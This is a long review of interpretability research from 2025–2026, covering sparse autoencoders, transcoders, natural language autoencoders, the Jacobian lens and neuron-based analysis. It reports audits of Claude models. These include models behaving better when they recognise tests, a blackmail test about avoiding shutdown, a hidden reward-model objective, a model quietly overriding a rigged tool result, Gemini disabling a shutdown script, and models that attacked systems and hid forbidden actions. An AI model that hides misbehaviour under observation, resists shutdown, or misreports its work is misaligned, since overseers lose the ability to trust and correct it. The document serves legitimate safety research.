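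A cross-layer transcoder's graph can show one step where the model took two. For example, a model might check in one layer whether A and B are both present, then combine the result with C in a later layer. The transcoder can learn a single early latent for "A, B and C together" that writes the results of both steps. The sparsity penalty favours this because it uses one active latent instead of two. Researchers have demonstrated this fault in a toy model with a known circuit and found preliminary signs of it in real language models. It resembles the "blue square" problem in SAEs, where training favours one combined latent over two true ones.

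Circuit tracing spread quickly. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led development of free software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. By the end of May 2025, anyone could explore the graphs on Neuronpedia.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Later that year, Lindsey's team used a much simpler tool to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Google DeepMind's account of the audit, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The 0% rate was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

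Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts. When Anthropic's researchers later audited Claude Opus 4.6, they made such vectors from one prompt that stated the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so more misbehaviour may have remained hidden. But adding or subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so some of the misbehaviour may have been a side effect. Google DeepMind considers distinguishing such side effects from the misbehaviour that steering reveals a core difficulty of this kind of work.

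DeepMind's team pointed out that the researchers had needed to understand very little about the model. SAEs did not beat the vector, which fits the earlier steering results, because Lindsey's team already knew which concept it wanted to suppress and could write a pair of prompts that isolated it.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that is trained to reconstruct activations, like an SAE, but uses English text in place of a dictionary. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the negative study of SAE probes, was by then at Anthropic and was one of its three lead authors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text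 back into an activation. Training works like this:

1. Take an activation, h, from a middle or late layer of the original model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert it into the verbaliser's prompt in the place where a token's embedding would normally go. The verbaliser writes an explanation of up to a few hundred tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only this explanation. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer from which h came, and a learned linear step turns its last activation into the rebuilt version, ĥ.
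4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce ||h − ĥ||², and reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small error.

The verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement because it outputs discrete words, and gradients cannot pass back through them. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or readable. The two copies could learn a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises a passage, the verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this training alone, the reconstructions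 explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80%, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable.

To check whether the explanations relied on a private code, they shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

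A researcher can read these explanations immediately, but must study the text that activates an SAE latent to work out what the latent means. The explanations also aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts. However, researchers can no longer say exactly how much each concept contributes to the reconstruction.

### Findings from audits of Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". Some of the new lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The explanation included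 something that affected the rhyme, but apparently not the whole plan.

In a more practical case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples. As with the question marks in DeepMind's harmful-intent data, the researchers could confirm the finding without relying on the tool that led them to it.

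In another case, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand. The team then checked this with an attribution graph made from SAE latents. In the graph, latents for "ends with 91" were active before the tool ran and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. SAEs were still useful here as a slower and more exact check on a hypothesis from another method.

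### Evaluation awareness that models don't mention

Researchers usually notice evaluation awareness when a model writes that it seems to be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness that the model doesn't put in writing. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the response as showing evaluation awareness if any explanation indicated that the model recognised a test.

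Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of responses in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned this. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. A response counted if any one of 50 explanations showed such signs, which could easily create false alarms, but the low rate in ordinary use suggests that there were few, at least on that kind of text.

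Nobody can directly check what the model recognised, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to make them more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 tests. For instance, they turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab.

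The rates still don't measure the share of tests that the model recognises. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method detected awareness less often than the model's written reasoning expressed it. This was partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But explanations for tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it either, so the method can also miss awareness near the tokens it samples.

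### The hidden objective without the documents

The team also returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the auditing game. This time they trained both the SAE and the natural language autoencoder only on generic text, without the synthetic documents about reward-model biases. An AI agent investigated the model and won if its report showed that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

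Anthropic reports that agents with the new method won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the method won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but these are of little use to an auditor who already knows about the bias. They had no latent for the idea that reward models have biases.

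The comparison was not quite even, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about the biases from the documents. It may have recalled them from its own weights instead of reading them from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves attribute the result to training that draws out knowledge the model already had. This doesn't matter to an auditor who just wants a lead, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the method reads activations better than an SAE does.

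The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a grading rule that counted evidence from inside the model towards a win. This was reasonable, since the old rule had undervalued such evidence, but it would have favoured the new method.

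Searching the data remained a strong alternative to the new method. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. The new method didn't help in this case and was almost a distraction. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they assumed the problem had arisen there and rarely looked elsewhere. In this second case, the new method raised their success rate.

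### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements. One for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were more often right about general themes than about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. They recommend reading explanations for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

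The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. The objective evidently does little to discourage false claims by the verbaliser, much as better reconstruction had not made SAE latents noticeably easier to understand. A reader can catch a false claim about a passage by reading the passage, but has no equivalent check for a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader, which is the sort of claim an auditor most wants to make.

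The method also requires a lot of computation. It generates hundreds of tokens to explain each activation, so covering every token of a 1,000-token conversation would take several hundred thousand tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts or for monitoring a model throughout training.

### The Jacobian lens

Another method from 2026, the Jacobian lens, has the narrower aim of identifying the words that a model is ready to produce at a given moment. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each number in a result would change if each number in the input changed slightly. These slopes vary from one position in a text to another, so the lens averages them over many positions. This gives a single linear map for each layer,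 which researchers can use to turn an activation into a list of words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. Each pattern is linked to a particular word, which may never appear in the model's output. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about and can change them on request, but it is less able to report on the rest of its processing. The researchers compare this to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and reason with. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

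The lens is therefore well suited to finding thoughts that a model could put into words but hasn't. According to Gurnee and colleagues, most of a model's processing happens outside the J-space, so the lens can't provide the complete inventory that researchers once hoped to get from SAEs.

The average can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to positions with erratic slopes. Their version sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

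### Dictionary learning in 2026

Anthropic's researchers kept working on dictionaries while these newer methods appeared. In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that a latent's connections to later parts of a model predict whether it will be good for steering. This addresses the problem that had hurt SAEs' performance in AxBench, where a latent that detected a concept often failed to produce it. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in *Circuits Updates*.

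The ambition to read a whole network like a computer program also survived. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) pursued it with a one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but a program-like description has to hold for every input, so they studied the fixed weights that connect one latent to another. All latents communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than latents, so two latents that are never active together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful. This interference would remain even with a perfect dictionary. Turner and colleagues tried to identify it by measuring how much each connection affects the model's outputs and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions.

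### The December 2026 update

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also pursues new ways of describing what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction, and does basic research on model cognition and how training generalises.

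Lindsey argues that changes in AI models make it more urgent to develop and use methods that inspect activations directly. People can often monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but this works less well if more of the reasoning happens internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

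Lindsey's other main reason is that models have started to cause real incidents. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such incidents, investigators need to find out what drove the model's decisions and explain it to the public. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into this work.

When Google DeepMind explained its own change of direction a year earlier, it also pointed to more capable models and wanted work that would produce useful results soon. But much of its case came from disappointment with the old programme. It cited the error that dictionaries leave behind, and also self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one, so that the experiment misleads them about what the disabled part did. It also doubted that existing methods would work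 on models that reason at length, use tools and act over many turns. Lindsey's argument about monitoring and incidents, by contrast, would justify a change of priorities even if the old programme had been going well.

The two teams also differ on methods. Anthropic has used simple tools, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but it has invested in new and expensive ones, such as natural language autoencoders, more readily than DeepMind's advice would suggest. Part of the disagreement may be about how long models' written reasoning will stay informative. Reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning largely explained why it had disabled a shutdown script, but this would not work on a model that made the same decision without writing down why.

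## Neurons, probes and weights as alternatives

SAEs, transcoders and natural language autoencoders all require training a second network to describe the model being studied. Researchers accepted this extra step largely because the model's own neurons had seemed uninterpretable. In autumn 2026, several groups challenged this view. Older alternatives include computing simple directions from labelled examples and decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations.

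### The case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence that led it away from neurons. Cammarata, who had studied individual neurons at OpenAI years earlier, calls the essay a working hypothesis. He disputes the superposition explanation of polysemantic neurons, which is that a network short of neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely interfere.

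Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. Another famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both.

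Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense, which Cammarata blames on weak tools and flaws in the architecture. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for specific kinds. If networks used superposition to cope with a shortage of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts instead.

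This is good evidence about one family of image models, but the finding may not hold in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* had produced the effect in tiny networks, and *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect it. If concepts are sparse and neuron activations can't be negative, the best code gives each concept its own neuron when there are enough neurons, and spreads concepts across several neurons when there are too few.

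Other researchers had already warned against equating polysemantic neurons with superposition, for example in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The interpretable latents found in 2023 therefore did not prove that the underlying neurons represented features in superposition.

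Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the stream. A large model can have over a million neurons but only a few thousand residual stream dimensions, so those directions must overlap. Researchers trained many SAEs on the residual stream, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The stream has no neurons of its own, so reading neurons is not a direct substitute for those SAEs.

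### Meanings that grow from one another

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things. He attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

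A judgement that two meanings are related is weak evidence by itself, because people can find a link between almost any two concepts. Watching a neuron during training provides stronger evidence. In this example, "diy" came before "do it yourself", so nobody had to invent the link afterwards.

Cammarata also describes preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activity, because the two signs can have different meanings. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

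He warns against taking the 90% too seriously. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

### The companion study

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its layers' neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to only a few of them.

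They define a neuron as one hidden unit of an MLP and measure its value after the nonlinearity. In this type of model the value is

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the MLP's input and g and u are two learned directions. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the neuron's value is about −5.7. It then subtracts its output direction from the residual stream instead of adding it, which is why Cammarata counts two poles.

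When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons had caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado", and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

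Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which another model used for three tasks:

- **Detection:** it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** it predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. These predictions repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what could be repaired.
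- **Synthesis:** it wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because random text is rarely related to a neuron's topic, so a description that is much too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues had noted the same problem with descriptions of latents. The synthesis test is harder to pass with a vague description because it requires a successful prediction about new text, but it covers only the top of a neuron's activation range.

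The study also includes random-direction baselines, which matter because short descriptions might fit arbitrary combinations of neurons about as well as single neurons. Neurons would then be readable, but there would be no special reason to treat them as the model's units. The 95% and 73% scores are for neurons alone, so they aren't enough to determine whether this is the case.

### Why the 2023 scores were so low

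In 2023, the rater in Bricken and colleagues' study could not guess what the median neuron represented. That year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the increase from 1.7% to 90% comes from a change in what researchers measure.

Bricken and colleagues' rater looked at the whole range of activation values, whereas Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the extremes and defend this by showing that the model barely depends on the rest. If they are right, the 2023 ratings penalised neurons for activity that had little effect. Counting each pole separately also improves the figures, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative is polysemantic by the old standard but counts as two poles with a single meaning each by the new one.

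Better tools explain some of the remaining difference. Cammarata's own tool had listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron was active on both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. Its output was "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author, though the neuron seems polysemantic if one looks only at its inputs. An automated description from 2024, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

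Newer models also help make neurons clearer, at least in vision. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, so better tools alone had not made them clear. For language models, it is much harder to separate the effect of newer models from that of better tools. Running the 2026 tools on the 2023 models would help. A fair comparison would also run those tools on SAE latents, whose descriptions might improve too. Until then, new scores for neurons can't show that neurons have caught up with latents.

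### Objections and replications

Reactions to the essay ranged from excitement to dismissal. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, speaking before the companion study came out, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field, because he estimates that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still unexplained.

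Hilton's objection would still apply if every neuron had an accurate description, because a million descriptions do not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far. The debate has commercial stakes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire.

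The most direct test so far is inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

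| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether this counts as sparse depends on the purpose. Because the share is small, most neurons can be ignored on a given token, but nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one word. An attribution graph starts with about a hundred active latents per token, but the transcoders behind it reproduce the model much less faithfully.

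Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons their procedure keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives only computer code has no chance to respond to recipes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. They have yet to run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity, or to test Cammarata's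 90% figure.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem, which is that descriptions may work only on the kind of text used to test them. Safety researchers most need explanations for unexpected behaviour, so the post suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. SAEs had trouble with unfamiliar data too, as the harmful-intent test showed.

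### Circuits and safety tasks

The revival of neurons began before Cammarata's work. In November 2025 researchers at the laboratory Transluce showed that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of SAE latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, attributes the earlier preference for SAEs partly to how researchers had compared the two.

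According to *Literature Review*, a summary of the paper, the researchers made two changes. They used RelP, a better method of assigning credit for the output, and traced circuits through the MLP's activations instead of its outputs. An MLP's output is a vector in the residual stream, so comparing SAEs with that vector's individual positions was too easy a test for the SAEs, as it had been in the work of Cunningham and colleagues.

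*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that work together, without specifying their functions in advance. A group is necessary if removing it substantially changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays about the same when all the other MLP neurons in the same layers are removed. In one case, six neurons and four that are always on could replace all the MLP neurons in six layers with a median KL divergence of only 0.053, where zero means the predictions are unchanged. Many prompts remained unexplained, either because the search failed or because some computations use many neurons.

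To test whether single neurons have readable outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's output direction into words. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning overall, since the "John" neuron meets the same standard but is used for two unrelated facts. They also found that facts depend on many neurons, which usually represent related concepts.

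In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on the kinds of tasks where SAEs had struggled. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons' output directions worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models when each neuron was compared with its counterpart in the original model, which requires access to both models' weights. Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to study unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

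Neurons need no dictionary or extra training, so these methods could in principle have come before SAEs. But they used newer tools, including capable AI agents and, in Shone and Dunlap's case, a lens that Anthropic published only in July 2026.

### Simple directions from 2023

Linear probes and differences of means are older than the SAE boom, and they beat SAEs in most of the later benchmarks.

Some of the evidence for differences of means was available early. In a comment on DeepMind's March 2025 announcement, a researcher described experiments from the 2023 round of the MATS programme that compared ways of finding a direction for a concept. The researcher wrote that these experiments should probably have received more attention. Linear probes classified text very well but mostly relied on spurious correlations, and their directions were no use for steering or for removing the concept.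 The difference of means worked well for both classification and steering. Principal components predicted less well but were quite good for changing behaviour.

A good classifier can be a bad steering vector. Suppose a concept moves activations by (1, 0), while something unrelated moves them back and forth strongly along (1, 1). The best classifier uses the direction (1, −1), because the unrelated movement doesn't change activations along it. That movement averages out over many examples, so the difference of means is (1, 0), the concept's actual effect. Steering with (1, −1) would also change the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

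The results appeared only as one figure in *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper about reading and controlling models with such directions. The researcher later thought they might have deserved their own paper. The group had not compared the directions with SAEs, which others were just starting to develop. The finding about steering did not depend on anything learned from SAEs, and AxBench reached a similar conclusion about the difference of means in 2025. The warning about spurious correlations has held up less well, at least for harmful intent, where DeepMind's linear probe transferred almost perfectly to new data after the team cleaned the training set.

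### Parameter decomposition

An SAE describes the activations that pass through a model, but the model's weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far an input points along v and writes the result along u. If the input is at right angles to v, researchers can remove the piece for that input without changing the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. An extra component makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

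Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any input, and any combination of the others can be removed without ruining the output. Suppose two unneeded pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same number. Removing only one would ruin the output, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unneeded pieces together would miss the problem. Earlier versions of the method checked random combinations, while this one searches for the most damaging ones.

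Parameter decomposition methods, first introduced in January 2025, recovered known mechanisms in toy models. By April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues had applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than with transcoders, similar interpretability, and less feature splitting. The method also worked on attention layers, where they found computations spread over several heads. As a demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

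The developers made these comparisons themselves, on a model about as large as the smaller of the two that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that looking for separate mechanisms in real networks requires first accepting that they exist. They work at the same company as Cammarata but don't share his confidence in neurons, which they say don't always correspond to individual, interpretable computations.

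Parameter decomposition doesn't use SAEs, but Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to avoid problems that SAE research had revealed, such as feature splitting. Several of these researchers had also worked on SAEs. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun tried SAEs on artificial data in 2022, and Bart Bussmann led the work on Matryoshka SAEs.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a new model to be easier to interpret, instead of analysing an existing one. A team at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and its role is easier to follow. Neuronpedia now features the project beside its pages for ordinary MLP neurons.

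One of the researchers said in an online discussion that the main result was that circuits which had once required a large, tangled set of SAE latents could now be written down simply. He saw this as adding a second constraint to the one behind SAEs, which make activations sparse but leave the connections between latents dense. The sparse models contain no SAE, but the idea grew out of SAE research. Leo Gao, who led the project, had also led OpenAI's SAE work on GPT-4.

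The main drawback is the extra compute needed for training. One commenter in the same discussion estimated that the method would take 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount. The researcher thought this was too pessimistic, since the team had barely tried to make training efficient, but he did not expect it to become as efficient as ordinary training. He argued that a readable model one GPT generation behind the best would still be very valuable for working out how such models work.

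The original poster made a deeper objection, that sparsity is a guess about how a network organises its concepts. If the guess is wrong, researchers get a mess and learn little about what to try next. The researcher agreed that sparsity was a crude guess, but replied that SAE latents already seemed closer to a model's concepts than neurons did, and that sparse weights had come a little closer still. Cammarata would dispute the comparison with neurons. Even if training with sparse weights works, it explains only the models trained that way, so it can't yet help anyone audit a model already in use.

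## Whether the enthusiasm sped up exploration or crowded out alternatives

Researchers went from applying SAEs to a one-layer research model to applying them to a commercial one in seven months. Ten months later, one of the leading teams stopped doing fundamental research on them. This may have been healthy science, in which researchers tried a promising idea at full speed, found its limits and moved on, or a fad that distracted them from simpler methods they already had. Deciding between the two would require knowing what the same people would have done if SAEs had been less exciting, which nobody can observe.

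### How the failures compare

Researchers tested five uses of SAEs against strong, simpler methods:

| Use | Prediction | First strong baseline | Who reported the failure | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Probes on a few latents would generalise better | Linear probes, in the same study | Google DeepMind's team | Finding flaws in datasets |
| Probing with poor data | Latents would help most when data were scarce or noisy | Several classifiers, in the same study | Researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind | Showing several patterns in a dataset at once |
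| Unlearning | Suppressing latents would remove knowledge precisely | Fine-tuning, in the same study | A group that included DeepMind's Arthur Conmy | Attempts with modified interventions |
| Steering | Latents would give cleaner directions | Prompting and trained methods, in AxBench, within a year of the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration | A mostly Stanford group with a rival method | Steering with carefully chosen latents |
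| Removing gender bias (SHIFT) | People could remove a concept without labels for it | Deleting gendered words, about a year later | A separate post, whose result Marks accepted | The argument for trying harder problems |

Studies that began with a task compared SAEs with a strong baseline from the start. Work on steering and SHIFT began with impressive demonstrations, and strong comparisons came months later, so for most of 2024 it looked like better evidence for SAEs than it was. Google DeepMind's team admits that, while working on SAEs, it "would certainly have predicted" that they would help to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness. The strong comparison took longest for circuits. Researchers did not show that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of latents until November 2025, two years after the first readable latents.

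Even researchers who use baselines can stop checking too early. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the probing team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", but the gains disappeared each time it looked harder for an alternative. The team kept looking even though it wanted SAEs to succeed. A less careful team would have published the early gains, and some of the positive results of 2024 probably came about this way.

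To their credit, researchers who had committed to SAEs reported most of the negative results. This makes the results more believable, because they had good reason to give SAEs a fair chance.

Discovery was the main use of SAEs to survive, and it has faced fewer strict tests than detection or steering. Google DeepMind considers its work on known and unknown entities more important as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for its findings about hallucination. But the team also writes that comparisons with baselines are crucial for claims about methods. By that standard, the work should be compared with a difference of means computed from the same labels.

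### How much attention SAEs received

The most useful count of papers comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey that sorts research by agenda. Its web page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers under sparse coding, the survey's name for SAEs and related methods. Sparse coding is the largest category, with a little over a fifth of the 202 papers across all 14 categories. Reverse engineering has 33, activation engineering (which includes steering) has 15, and pragmatic interpretability has 3.

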